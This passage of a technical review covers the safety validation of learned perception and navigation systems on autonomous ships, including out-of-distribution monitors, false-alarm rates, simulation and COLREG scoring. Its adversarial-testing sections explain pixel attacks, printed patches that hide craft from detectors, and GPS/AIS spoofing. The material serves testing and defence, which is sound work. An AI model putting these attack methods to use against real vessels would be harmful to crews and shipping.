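A different check uses a digital twin, a model that imitates a particular ship. The twin predicts the ship's next speed, heading and rate of turn from its recent motion and rudder commands. A large difference between prediction and measurement may indicate a faulty sensor, a damaged rudder or unfamiliar water conditions. The check is useful for collision-avoidance systems trained by reinforcement learning, because shallow water can change how a ship turns while the camera images still look ordinary.

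Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison by Averly and Chao in which no scoring method came first on every dataset and model, although softmax confidence was the best overall. Softmax confidence can therefore be useful for ranking images even when its probabilities are wrong. Hodge and colleagues also distinguish monitors built into the model from separate ones. A built-in monitor needs less computation, but its performance is closely tied to the model's, so the same fault could affect both.

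### Ship images and outliers

A monitor's alarm threshold determines how many unfamiliar inputs it catches and how many normal inputs it wrongly flags. AUROC, a common summary of performance across all thresholds, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because a ship has to run the monitor at a single threshold, studies also report FPR95, the false-positive rate at a threshold where the monitor correctly identifies 95 per cent of the positive class.

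Becktor, Schöller and colleagues point out in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) that FPR95 has two meanings. If unfamiliar inputs are the positive class, FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that the monitor flags while catching 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. If normal inputs are the positive class, it is the share of unfamiliar inputs that get past a monitor that accepts 95 per cent of the normal ones. Papers often don't specify which definition they use, so a surveyor has to ask.

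The team trained a classifier for the GreenHopper, a vessel intended to cross the Limfjord in Denmark autonomously. Their SHIPS dataset has about 14,000 images in seven classes, including red and green buoys, kayaks and commercial vessels. For one version of the model, they created artificial outliers by sampling unlikely feature values around each class, and trained the network to give these a different energy from real images. They ran this model ten times per image with 10 per cent dropout. They added logit normalisation in a further version, which stops the model from reducing its training error just by making the logits larger.

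| Method on SHIPS | Outliers accepted when 95% of normal images pass | Normal images flagged when 95% of outliers are caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 54.7% | 48.6% | 0.876 |
| Artificial outliers | 32.3% | 44.2% | 0.905 |
| Artificial outliers and ten dropout runs | 30.6% | 39.4% | 0.924 |
| The same with logit normalisation | 76.3% | 62.5% | 0.799 |

Even the best method flagged 39.4 per cent of normal images, despite a seemingly good AUROC of 0.924. Logit normalisation made the result much worse on SHIPS, although on CIFAR10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs, it had reduced the share of normal images flagged from 25.9 to 12.0 per cent. Becktor and colleagues suggest that SHIPS is harder because it is small and dominated by certain vessel types. Logit normalisation lowered classification accuracy on SHIPS only from 97.3 to 96.7 per cent, so a developer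 who checked accuracy alone would hardly have noticed that detection had become worse.

The outliers came from general image collections that include textures, house numbers and indoor scenes. A ferry in thick fog resembles the training images more closely than a house number does, so these results may overstate performance in the cases that matter at sea. Methods newer than this 2023 study may do better, but a good score on a general benchmark does not replace a test on ship images.

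### Predicting an unfamiliar state

*Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) describes ODDIT, a system designed to warn before the vessel reaches an unfamiliar state. ODDIT uses the last 60 seconds of data to predict the next 60 seconds of motion, one second at a time. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses each predicted state into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder has learned only from normal operation, it should reconstruct unfamiliar states poorly. ODDIT raises an alarm if the reconstruction error is more than three standard deviations above the average in training.

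Isaku and colleagues say they chose this threshold to reduce missed events, even if that meant some false alarms. But a high threshold flags fewer states, which leads to fewer false alarms and more missed events.

ODDIT was tested on simulations of two cargo ships, two underwater vehicles and the Otter, a small uncrewed surface vessel. It was trained on normal routes and zigzags, then tested with two-minute disturbances: random errors in the measured position, rudder angles of 40 to 50 degrees instead of the normal 10 to 30, and a current of 0.65 instead of 0.5 metres per second. Only the Remus 100, one of the underwater vehicles, was tested with all three.

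| Disturbance | Vessels tested | Normal states flagged when ODDIT catches 95% of unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger current | Otter and both underwater vehicles | 0.01 to 0.3% |
| Position errors | The same three and one cargo ship | 0.7 to 16.6% |
| Extreme rudder angles | Both cargo ships and one underwater vehicle | 1.2 to 35.3% |

The nearly perfect results for current don't apply to the cargo ships, because their simulations didn't include current. Isaku and colleagues also list current speed as a possible input to their models. If ODDIT received it, the change could have appeared directly in its input data, which would make the test much easier than on a ship where the current has to be inferred from the ship's motion.

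The false-alarm rate was highest, at 35.3 per cent, for the 160-metre cargo ship in zigzags with a normal rudder angle of 30 degrees. Hard but permitted turns resemble a rudder fault. A collision-avoidance system is most likely to order such a turn in an emergency, when a false alarm would be particularly unwelcome.

A simpler method, which compared the twin's predictions directly with the measured motion, did about as well as ODDIT for currents. It did better for the underwater vehicle with extreme rudder angles, but worse for both cargo ships. A developer should therefore try the simple comparison before adding an autoencoder.

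The scores measure how well ODDIT separates normal from unfamiliar states, not how many seconds of warning it gives. ODDIT cannot predict a sudden rudder fault from 60 seconds of normal motion, so it can only warn of one after the fault has begun to affect the data. A slow change could leave more time for a warning.

The 95 per cent threshold is also easier to set in a study than on a ship, because researchers can use labelled examples of the disturbance to find it. A developer has to set the threshold in advance, without knowing which unfamiliar conditions the ship will meet. This also applies to the SHIPS results.

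A related system in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) also reports its confidence in each decision. In every vessel scenario, at least 57 per cent of its predictions were both in-distribution and confident. The rest can't all count as false alarms, because the tests included real disturbances. A designer would still have to decide what the ship does when the monitor's confidence is low.

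### Seven hundred false alarms an hour

Even a monitor that catches nearly everything unfamiliar can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Let π be the share of frames that are OOD, t the share of these that the monitor catches, and a the share of normal frames it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)a)

Suppose 1 per cent of frames are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the monitor catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 20 per cent of normal frames. In 10,000 frames, it catches 95 of the 100 OOD frames and flags 1,980 of the 9,900 normal ones. Only 95 of its 2,075 alarms, or about 5 per cent, are correct. At one frame a second, it raises about 700 false alarms an hour.

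The table shows the same calculation for measured false-alarm rates. The calculation assumes that 1 per cent of inputs are OOD, that the monitor catches 95 per cent of them, and that it processes one input a second.

| Monitor and test | Normal inputs flagged | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODDIT, Otter in a stronger current | 0.05% | 2 | 95% |
| Worked example | 20% | 713 | 5% |
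| ODDIT, cargo ship in 30-degree zigzags | 35.3% | 1,257 | 3% |
| Best method on SHIPS | 39.4% | 1,405 | 2% |

For half the alarms to be right, the monitor could flag no more than about 1 per cent of normal frames. It would still raise 34 false alarms an hour, more than an officer could reasonably investigate during a watch. If OOD frames were ten times rarer, the false-alarm rate would have to be about ten times lower.

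The monitor's alarm count gives a useful estimate of π, which the previous section described as the hardest number to obtain, only if the developer knows the false-alarm rate a very precisely in the waters where the ship is sailing. If the monitor flags a share r of all frames, then π = (r − a)/(t − a). In the example, r is 0.2075 and a is 0.20, which correctly gives π = 0.01. But if the developer believes that a is 0.19, the estimate rises to 0.023, and if the developer believes that a is 0.21, the estimate is negative.

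### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can reduce false alarms by combining several frames. For example, it could raise an alarm only when it flags at least seven frames in a block of ten. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of a false alarm in a normal block is 0.09 per cent, or about one false alarm every three hours at one frame a second. The chance of catching a block that is entirely out-of-distribution is 99.9 per cent.

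The improvement makes the alarm slower. If every OOD frame is flagged, the alarm takes about 7 seconds when conditions change at the start of a block, and up to 13 seconds when they change too late in a block to collect seven flags. A ship at 12 knots travels about 80 metres in 13 seconds, which hardly matters in open water but could matter in a harbour entrance.

More seriously, consecutive frames are not independent. If low sun makes the monitor flag a normal frame, the monitor will probably flag the next nine as well. In the extreme case, where all ten frames get the same result, the chance of a false alarm per block returns to 20 per cent, and the crew gets about 70 false alarms an hour. The developer has to measure the false-alarm rate on whole voyages, because a rate calculated from separate images can be far too low.

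The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method adapts the delay to the size of the change. Isaku and colleagues describe its use on prediction errors for road vehicles. If z_t is the latest score, measured in standard deviations above its normal average, a common version updates a running total S:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

With k = 0.5 and an alarm limit of S = 5, a lasting rise of three standard deviations triggers the alarm after two readings, and a rise of one standard deviation triggers it after ten. Small random variations mostly cancel out, because each reading near the average lowers S. A higher alarm limit would reduce false alarms further but lengthen both delays.

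Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over different lengths of time, because some changes are sudden and others gradual. On a ship, a failed floodlight changes the image at once, while salt may build up on the lens over hours. A monitor that compares each frame only with frames from the last few minutes could end up treating the salt as normal.

### What a monitor adds to the evidence for safety

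Hodge and colleagues argue that developers should set measurable requirements for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection at the start, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given detection rate. A requirement for "a robust OOD detector" is too vague to test. For a ship, the requirements should also include the maximum detection delay and number of false alarms per day, since these determine whether the crew can use the monitor.

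The monitor needs validation like any other learned model. One trained on fog and glare may recognise both and still miss smoke. Hodge and colleagues warn that models can perform well on known kinds of OOD data and poorly on new ones, so the test should include kinds not used for training or for setting the threshold. Hodge and colleagues also cite a study of 20 detection methods, which generally did worse after training on images with unreliable labels. Many of the methods couldn't separate misclassified familiar images from OOD ones.

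An unfamiliar input doesn't always cause an error. The object detector may still recognise a ferry repainted in colours absent from the training data. An alarm from the monitor would correctly flag the image as unfamiliar, but would be unnecessary for safety. Developers should therefore report how often alarms coincide with missed vessels or other mistakes, as well as with unfamiliar images.

Familiar-looking images can also cause errors. The best SHIPS monitor ran on a model that misclassified 2.7 per cent of its own dataset's test images, none of which were outliers. Becktor and colleagues found that mutual information, a measure of disagreement between dropout runs, was on average about seven times as high for misclassified images as for correctly classified ones. But all ten runs can still agree on the wrong answer for an individual image.

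We can use the error formula from the previous section to estimate how much a monitor could help. In that example, familiar inputs added 0.00010 to the total error rate and OOD inputs added 0.00018, for a total of 0.00028. Suppose the monitor catches 95 per cent of OOD inputs and a person then handles them without mistakes. If the missed inputs have the same error rate as other OOD inputs, the OOD share falls to 0.000009 and the total to about 0.00011. If the object detector gets every missed input wrong, the total is 0.00015. Both would be large improvements, but only because the detector in this example rarely errs on familiar inputs.

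### From the alarm to the person who takes over

An alarm from the camera's monitor could put the container ship into a degraded state or, if the ship can no longer stay within its Operational Envelope, a fallback state. The IMO calls for alerts when the need for a fallback state is recognised, when the ship enters one, and when the ship leaves its envelope and cannot enter one. If the ship also goes beyond the fallback state, a contingency plan applies.

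Stopping is an obvious fallback state, but it can be dangerous in a traffic lane. Under the Code, being in a fallback state should not create an intolerable risk, and the risk assessment may require more than one independent fallback state. The designers have to define the conditions for entering the state and recovering from it, and be able to test them. A false alarm that stops the ship in a busy strait creates a hazard, so the same risk assessment should include the monitor's false-alarm rate.

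A monitor that raises hundreds of alarms an hour would also conflict with IMO's principles for alerts. Under these principles, a system should raise no more than one alert per situation where practicable and keep the total number low, especially for high-priority alerts. Each alert should help the operator understand the consequences and decide what to do. The message "Unfamiliar image" doesn't do this. "Camera unreliable to port, radar shows two targets" would be more useful, but the ship needs other sensors and software to produce it.

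IMO wants the person taking over to have "ample time and sufficient information", but gives no number of seconds. Suppose two ships are two miles apart and approaching head-on at 12 knots each. They would meet in five minutes. If the avoiding ship needs three minutes to turn and get clear, that leaves two minutes for the monitor to raise the alarm and the officer to understand the situation and choose a manoeuvre. If the camera first has problems when the ships are one mile apart, only two and a half minutes remain, which is too little time for the same turn.

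The Code also calls for an override that is simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls. Bureau Veritas' specimen report times the operator's override, but pressing a button is only the last part of a handover. A useful test would measure the time from the change in conditions until the ship is safe, with an operator who doesn't know what is about to happen.

*Foundation models on the bridge* describes a takeover test with part of this sequence. The participant plays a captain ashore who is responsible for several autonomous ferries. When a ferry meets an anomaly, it starts an evasive manoeuvre and its view appears at a remote-control station. The researchers then bring the participant to the station to assess the situation, take control and begin moving the boat towards the nearest dock. Starting the manoeuvre first gives the person more time, but the automation must choose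 a safe manoeuvre in a situation it doesn't recognise. Participants know from the briefing that an anomaly is coming, so they may react faster than an operator several uneventful hours into a watch.

A remote operator may see the surroundings through the same camera that caused the alarm. If the lens is covered in salt, the operator's picture is no better than the system's, and the operator needs radar or a second camera. Fog can also set off alarms on several ferries at once, but one operator can steer only one at a time. IMO allows operators to pass alerts for selected ships to another station, and suggests reviewing the approval when a remote centre takes on a second ship. That review should test the centre with simultaneous alarms, because staffing based on one ship's average alarm rate could leave some ships with no one to take over.

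## What does adversarial testing add?

The monitors in the previous section check for inputs that are unlike the training data, but someone can alter an image so that a detector fails while the image still looks ordinary. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) define adversarial inputs as familiar data modified intentionally so that a model fails with high confidence, and they expect general-purpose monitors to miss them. A developer therefore has to search for these failures before the ship sails.

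### The worst input in a stated set

A test score is an average over the images in the test set. In an adversarial test, the tester takes each image x, specifies which changes δ are allowed, and looks for the one that makes the model's error L as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit ε is the largest change allowed in any one pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255. With ε = 4, a pixel value of 100 may become any value from 96 to 104. If any allowed change makes the detector miss the ferry, the image counts as a failure.

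No computer could try every combination of changes to an image, so the tester uses an attack, which is a method of searching for a combination that makes the model fail. An attack can miss such combinations, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy on the same images. The worst-case accuracy may be much lower.

The Fast Gradient Sign Method finds a change in one step:

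x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇L gives how quickly the error would rise if that value increased. The sign function reduces each of these rates to +1, −1 or 0, so each pixel value moves up or down by the full ε, or stays the same if it has no effect on the error. The attack changes the image to increase the error and leaves unchanged the parameters that training adjusts to reduce it.

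For three pixels with values 100, 150 and 200, gradients of 0.02, −0.01 and 0.03, and ε = 4, the altered values are 104, 146 and 204. The error rises by about 4 × (0.02 + 0.01 + 0.03), or 0.24. A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels has about 1.2 million values, and in this attack all their small effects add up. If the tester moved each value up or down by 4 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the typical change in error would be about 1,100 times smaller (the square root of 1.2 million). Bureau Veritas' example report gives the test's purpose as measuring resilience to "noise or manipulation", but a model can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail under a slight change chosen to increase its error.

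### Why one step is not enough

The gradient gives the slope of the error at the original image, which may change a short distance away. Suppose that moving d grey levels in the attack's direction changes the error by 6d − d². The slope is positive at the start, so a one-step attack with ε = 8 moves the full eight levels, where the error is 16 lower than at the original image, making the image easier for the model. A multi-step attack moves one level at a time and recalculates the slope after each step. It stops at d = 3, where the slope is zero and the error is 9 higher than at the original image.

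The usual multi-step method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the one-step formula with a smaller step. After each repetition, it brings any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

One-step attacks can also fail because the calculated gradient is zero. This can happen through rounding when a classifier is so confident that its probability rounds to exactly 1, and the attack then leaves the input unchanged. Ferreira and colleagues list gradient hiding among the ways to harden a model. It can defeat a tester who relies on gradients without stopping an attacker who works out the change to the input on a similar model and reuses it. Similarly, a model trained on one-step examples can learn to resist one-step attacks but remain vulnerable to multi-step ones.

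Bureau Veritas calls the 0.88 in its example "strong robustness", but the example uses a single-step attack and doesn't state ε. The invented results below, all for one detector, show why that figure is weak evidence of robustness.

| ε (grey levels out of 255) | Accuracy, one-step attack | Accuracy, 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.09 |

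This detector passes the example's threshold of 0.85 at one grey level and fails at four, where the stronger attack makes it wrong on more than half the images. A second provider with a better model could report only 0.74 because it tested at ε = 8. A surveyor should ask for results at several values of ε, from a multi-step attack with several random starting points. The surveyor can also easily check the attack itself at ε = 128, where it could turn any image into uniform grey. If the model still scores 0.5 there, the attack isn't working.

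### What a certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a particular image alters the model's answer. Certificates give a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, while attacks give an upper limit. Suppose a model classifies 100 images correctly, an attack defeats it on 25 and the developer can certify 60. The worst-case accuracy on those 100 images is then between 0.60 and 0.75, because the attack failed on the other 15 but the developer could not certify them.

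One way to get a certificate is to calculate the range of values each part of the network can take. Suppose a tiny network has inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, calculates a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and answers "ship" if a − b − 0.5 is positive. If each input can change by up to ε = 0.05, a is at least 0.9 and b is at most 0.3, so the result is at least 0.1 and the answer is certified. With ε = 0.1, a could be as low as 0.8 and b as high as 0.4, which gives −0.1, so the method can't certify the answer. The answer is still safe, because the result equals 2x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. The method misses this because it allows a to be at its lowest while b is at its highest, which can't happen here. In a network with many layers, these overestimates of the range accumulate.

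Exact methods avoid the slack by checking cases separately. Most image networks contain units that are either on or off, and each unit that an allowed change to the image could switch doubles the number of cases. Fifty such units give about 10¹⁵ cases. Good software rules out most of them early, but exact proofs are still mostly for networks much smaller than a ship's detector. These proofs usually cover colour images 32 to 64 pixels across and changes of about one to eight grey levels.

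Randomised smoothing works with larger networks. The system classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. With a chosen level of confidence, that answer holds for any change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the share of copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84 give an R of about 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that is a third of a grey level per value. A haze that shifts every value by 30 levels has a size of about 46, some 90 times the certified limit.

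These proofs are more practical for small models with few inputs. For example, a developer could prove that a power model's estimate never falls as the headwind rises within the permitted range. The estimate could still be too low across that whole range, because the proof doesn't compare it with the ship's actual power. Developers who want to try this can consult ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard on formal methods for neural networks that Bureau Veritas lists.

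### Patches on hulls

An attacker at sea can't alter every pixel in another ship's camera image without breaking into the ship's computers, but could paint or print a pattern on something the camera sees. The pattern covers a small area, and its colours can differ greatly from the original colours. It also has to work from different distances and angles, so the attacker designs it using the average error over many simulated views.

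Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested such patches on images of small uncrewed attack craft seen by shore cameras guarding a port. He trained three detectors on a collection of 25,262 images. The patches used printable colours and spanned about 35 per cent of the shorter side of the box around the craft. All the tests were digital.

When the attacker had full access to the detector, the patch hid the craft in 6 of 33 attempts (18 per cent) on a small model and 8 of 35 (23 per cent) on a large one. Patches made on a related model succeeded in 18 to 29 per cent of attempts, but patches tried on a different type of detector succeeded in only 5 to 8 per cent. With samples this small, the 95 per cent interval for 6 out of 33 runs from about 9 to 34 per cent, so the differences between the full-access and related-model results could easily be due to chance.

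None of 420 attempts made a detector label the craft as a harmless boat. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.7 per cent, but each detector was tested repeatedly on only 33 to 37 images. With 35 independent images, the bound is about 8 per cent. Reifschneider cites an earlier study in which patches made a detector label cars as buses in over 90 per cent of trials, so a better attack might succeed on boats too.

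To separate the patch's effect from that of the viewing conditions, he counted only images in which the detector found the craft before the patch was added. Motion blur or a low camera angle can hide a craft even without a patch. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) raise a similar problem in *Adversarial Patch Attack for Ship Detection via Localized Augmentation*, which covers attacks on detectors of ships in overhead images. Altering the background too heavily while designing a patch can cause errors unrelated to the patch. A validation team that doesn't first check detection without the patch may blame an attack for the detector's weakness in poor weather.

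### Checking one sensor against another

A patch that hides a boat from the camera doesn't hide it from radar. Walter, Barrett and Tam tested a system built on this idea in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025), using data from an uncrewed vessel off Plymouth. Three detectors process the camera image, the radar display and the AIS display. The system raises its confidence in contacts whose detections match across sensors and lowers it for the rest.

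The attacks in these tests were meant to create false contacts. The table gives the mean squared error of the confidence, where 0 is ideal.

| Test | Detectors alone | Sensors combined | Another defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, genuine contacts | 0.171 | 0.121 | |
| Altered pixels | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (image compression) |
| Patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (training on patches) |
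| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | |

Combining the sensors completely removed the patch and the single false contact. JPEG compression did better on average against altered pixels, though Walter and colleagues warn that it can also erase small, distant boats. They write that combining sensors becomes more effective as the number of false contacts grows, but its error rose from 0 with one false contact to 0.514 with three, perhaps because several false contacts partly confirm one another.

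The name of an attack isn't enough to judge how hard the test was. For the patches, Walter and colleagues give the one-step formula under the name PGD, but report ten steps with ε = 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this ε allows changes of about 76 grey levels, which are easy to see.

Cross-checking can also lower the system's confidence in real boats. Suppose each of the system's three checks subtracts 0.3 from the confidence when a contact fails it. A camera contact with a confidence of 0.8 that fails all three drops to zero. That is the right result for a patch, but a fibreglass boat with no AIS and a weak radar echo could also drop to zero. In the test without attacks, combining the sensors reduced the average error but made the errors more variable, with a standard deviation of 0.24 instead of 0.17, so the system may have become less confident in some real contacts. The validation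 team should measure how many real small boats the system rejects, as well as how many false contacts.

A physical disguise can pass this kind of check, because both camera and radar detect the craft. Reifschneider therefore checks whether the craft moves as a boat of its apparent type would. A check on how fast craft were approaching the port flagged 94 to 95 per cent of simulated direct approaches at 15 to 20 knots by craft disguised as pleasure boats. It also flagged 4.3 per cent of real, harmless encounters.

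### False positions as a test condition

Ships encounter false satellite positions far more often than adversarial patches. Jamming drowns out satellite signals and leaves the receiver without a position, while spoofing replaces them with false signals that make it report a wrong one. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) examined AIS data from over 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They found 31 persistent hotspots of implausible movement, with strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22. One hotspot was at the place in the Red Sea where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground five months later, after a spoofing incident.

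The method looks for positions on land, speeds above 60 knots and departures of more than 5 kilometres from the predicted track. It would not count an error of a few hundred metres, although such an error could put a ship aground.

Interference has remained common in 2026. The maritime intelligence company Windward estimated that there were 5,131 jamming incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. In the Baltic, where the example container ship trades, a cargo ship's captain told Dagens PS (*Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön*, 2026) that he had no proper signal for a whole day in July and had to steer by hand because the autopilot stopped working. The director of the Royal Institute of Navigation is quoted in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* as saying that interference caused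 two groundings and a collision in 2025, which together cost close to $100 million.

A false position can make a collision-avoidance system show one vessel as two, or it can go unnoticed. Suppose the container ship's receiver puts it 500 metres east of its true position. Radar measures other vessels relative to the ship, so its ranges are still right. AIS reports their coordinates, and when the computer compares these with the ship's false position, every AIS contact appears 500 metres too far west. A nearby ferry then appears twice, once from radar and once from AIS, and the system may try to avoid both. If the ferry's receiver has the same error, the errors cancel and the ferry appears in the right place. Both ships are still charted 500 metres too far east, and without a second position source, nothing on either ship reveals the error before it reaches a shoal.

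A validation team can test this safely by replaying recorded voyages to the system in a laboratory and altering the data. The replays should include:

- no satellite position for several hours
- sudden jumps that imply impossible speeds
- a slow drift away from the true position
- AIS contacts with no radar echo, or with a stated size that doesn't fit the echo
- false or missing radar echoes.

Slow drift is the hardest of these to detect. A drift of half a metre per second puts the position 600 metres off after 20 minutes but changes the ship's apparent speed little. A check for sudden jumps would miss it, but a comparison with radar ranges to fixed marks could reveal it. For each replay, the team should record how long the system takes to detect the drift, whether it orders a manoeuvre because of the false data, and whether it returns to normal afterwards.

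Models that predict where other ships will go need a similar test. *DTP-Attack* (2026) distinguishes attacks that increase the error in predicted positions from attacks that make the model misjudge an intention. At sea, a prediction that is 100 metres out may do no harm, while one that shows a ship passing astern when it is about to cross ahead could cause a collision. The tester should therefore score the two kinds of attack separately.

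False data can occur without an attack. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an hour in January when ships approaching Los Angeles and Long Beach reported position failures. One container ship's recorded speed briefly exceeded 100 knots, and the coast guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause. A faulty transponder can also produce strange AIS data, so the system should respond to disagreement between sensors without needing to identify the cause.

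### Resistance to attack and resistance to weather

A model that withstands small pixel changes may still fail in fog, because fog changes pixels by much more. Suppose a hull is 60 grey levels darker than its background. In two-mile visibility, a boat one mile away keeps 22 per cent of its contrast, so the difference falls to 13 levels. That is a shift of 47 levels relative to the background, far more than the 8 allowed in a test with ε = 8.

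A model that resists adversarial attacks might also cope better with natural changes in the image, but results with general photographs are mixed. Training against small pixel changes has tended to improve performance with noise and some kinds of blur, but worsen it in fog and low contrast. This is probably because the training makes a model rely less on fine texture and more on broad contrast, which fog removes. Lohn's older tests found similar differences between brightness and noise, neither of which involves an attacker.

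Weather can also make an attack more likely to succeed. In Reifschneider's tests, severe glare and spray raised the patches' success rate by up to 22 percentage points, while a rough sea made little difference. An attack score from clear conditions can't replace a fog test, and if a ship might be attacked, the team has to test attacks and weather together.

### Is it worth testing merchant ships this way?

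Sceptics can point out that an attacker has easier ways to endanger a merchant ship than designing a patch. Reifschneider's patches mostly failed against a type of detector they weren't designed for, while an attacker can use a jammer or a disguise without knowing anything about the model. Instead of working on pixel attacks, testers could collect night-time images of unlit boats, which every ship meets.

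However, when hundreds of ships use the same detector, an attacker has only one model to study. Positioning interference can also affect ships that aren't its target. In *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, Hunt (2026) reports that it disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 untargeted commercial ships in and around the Gulf on 28 February.

Worst-case search can also uncover ordinary weaknesses if the tester chooses realistic changes. The search can vary the sun's height, the haze, the camera's tilt and the hull's colour instead of single pixels, moving at each step towards lower model confidence. It might find failures that occur only when three conditions combine, which pairwise tests can miss. The tester then needs real images of those conditions to confirm the failure, since it may come from the way the rendering software draws glare.

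Every validation plan for a merchant ship should include tests with false positions and a search over realistic conditions. A multi-step pixel attack with a stated ε takes little enough compute to add as a check for unusually fragile models. The need to test adversarial patches on hulls depends on the route and the cargo. Bureau Veritas asks operators to log suspected adversarial attacks. These logs could eventually show how common such attacks are, but a crew that finds a boat missing from the display will seldom be able to tell whether a patch or a bad camera angle was the cause.

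## How does simulation search for dangerous encounters?

If an adversarial test shows that a detector misses a ferry, operational simulation can show whether the ship would then hit it. Testers can also simulate encounters that would be too dangerous to stage at sea. Most possible encounters are harmless, so the testers' main problem is finding the few dangerous ones.

### The simulator's loop

*Towards simulation-based verification of autonomous navigation systems* describes a prototype test system built around a digital twin, which includes models of the ship's sensors, engines and rudder. A virtual world adds the weather, the geography and other ships, and a test manager chooses the encounters and scores the results. A simulator of this kind repeats the same loop, perhaps twice a second:

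1. Sensor models calculate what the ship's radar, AIS receiver and cameras would report from its present position.
2. The software under test reads these reports and orders a heading and speed.
3. Models of the autopilot, engine and rudder convert the orders into forces on the ship.
4. The ship model combines these forces with wind, waves and current to calculate the ship's new position.
5. The other ships move, either along fixed routes or in response to the ship under test.
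6. The simulator records everything for the scoring program.

The models in a ship simulation often come from different companies, which may not want to share their code. In co-simulation, each company supplies a sealed program with defined inputs and outputs, and a coordinating program passes values between them at set times. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, use co-simulation to connect separate models of a ship's hull, engine, rudder, autopilot and avoidance system. A tester can replace one avoidance system with another without rebuilding the simulator, but can't inspect either one to see why it made a manoeuvre.

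The sensor models determine how much of a learned system the simulation covers. The ship in this study has models for wind and current but none for radar or cameras, so the simulator tests avoidance decisions but not the detection of other ships. To include a camera detector, a simulator has to either generate images for it or hide ships from the avoidance system as often as the detector would miss them. Hiding ships is easier, but they need to stay hidden for realistic lengths of time, because a detector's misses in neighbouring frames are usually correlated.

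### Adding the ship's computer and crew

Testers can run the software on an ordinary computer, on the computer that will be installed on the ship, or on a mock-up bridge with officers at the controls.

| Form of simulation | Real parts | Speed | Typical faults it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | The program under test | Can be much faster than real time | Bad decisions |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The program and the ship's own control computer | Real time | Late messages, an overloaded processor, wrong signal formats |
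| Full-bridge | Bridge controls and officers, with the program running | Real time | Misunderstood alerts, slow takeovers |

Suppose each encounter lasts 90 minutes. A single hardware rig containing the ship's computer can run 16 a day, so 10,000 encounters would take about 20 months. Software running 100 times faster than real time on each of 64 processors would finish them in less than two and a half hours. Testers therefore do most of the searching in software and can repeat the worst encounters on the rig. A full-bridge simulator is the slowest to use, because officers need briefings and rest, but only it can measure whether a person takes over in time.

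### Turning COLREG into numbers

Most scoring methods use the closest point of approach (CPA), where two ships will be nearest to each other if both keep their course and speed. If r is the other ship's position relative to the ship under test, and v is its relative velocity, the time until the closest approach and the distance at that moment are

t_CPA = −(r · v)/(v · v)

D_CPA = |r + v · t_CPA|

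For example, the container ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship, three nautical miles to the north and three to the east, is heading west at 10 knots. With the eastward component first, r is (3, 3) and v is (−10, −12). The ships will be closest in 66/244 hours, or about 16 minutes, at a distance of 0.38 nautical miles. The other ship is on the container ship's starboard side, so under Rule 15 the container ship has to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. On its present course, it would cross ahead of the other ship.

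If the container ship immediately turns 40 degrees to starboard, it passes 1.28 miles from the other ship, on the correct side. The passing distance falls to 0.68 miles if the ship starts the turn after six minutes and to 0.27 miles if it starts after ten. These figures ignore the time the ship needs to turn. A scoring program can therefore check when the ship turns, by how many degrees, and how far from the other ship it passes. For open water, a tester might require the ship to start turning at least ten minutes before the closest approach, turn at least 30 degrees and pass at least 0.5 miles away.

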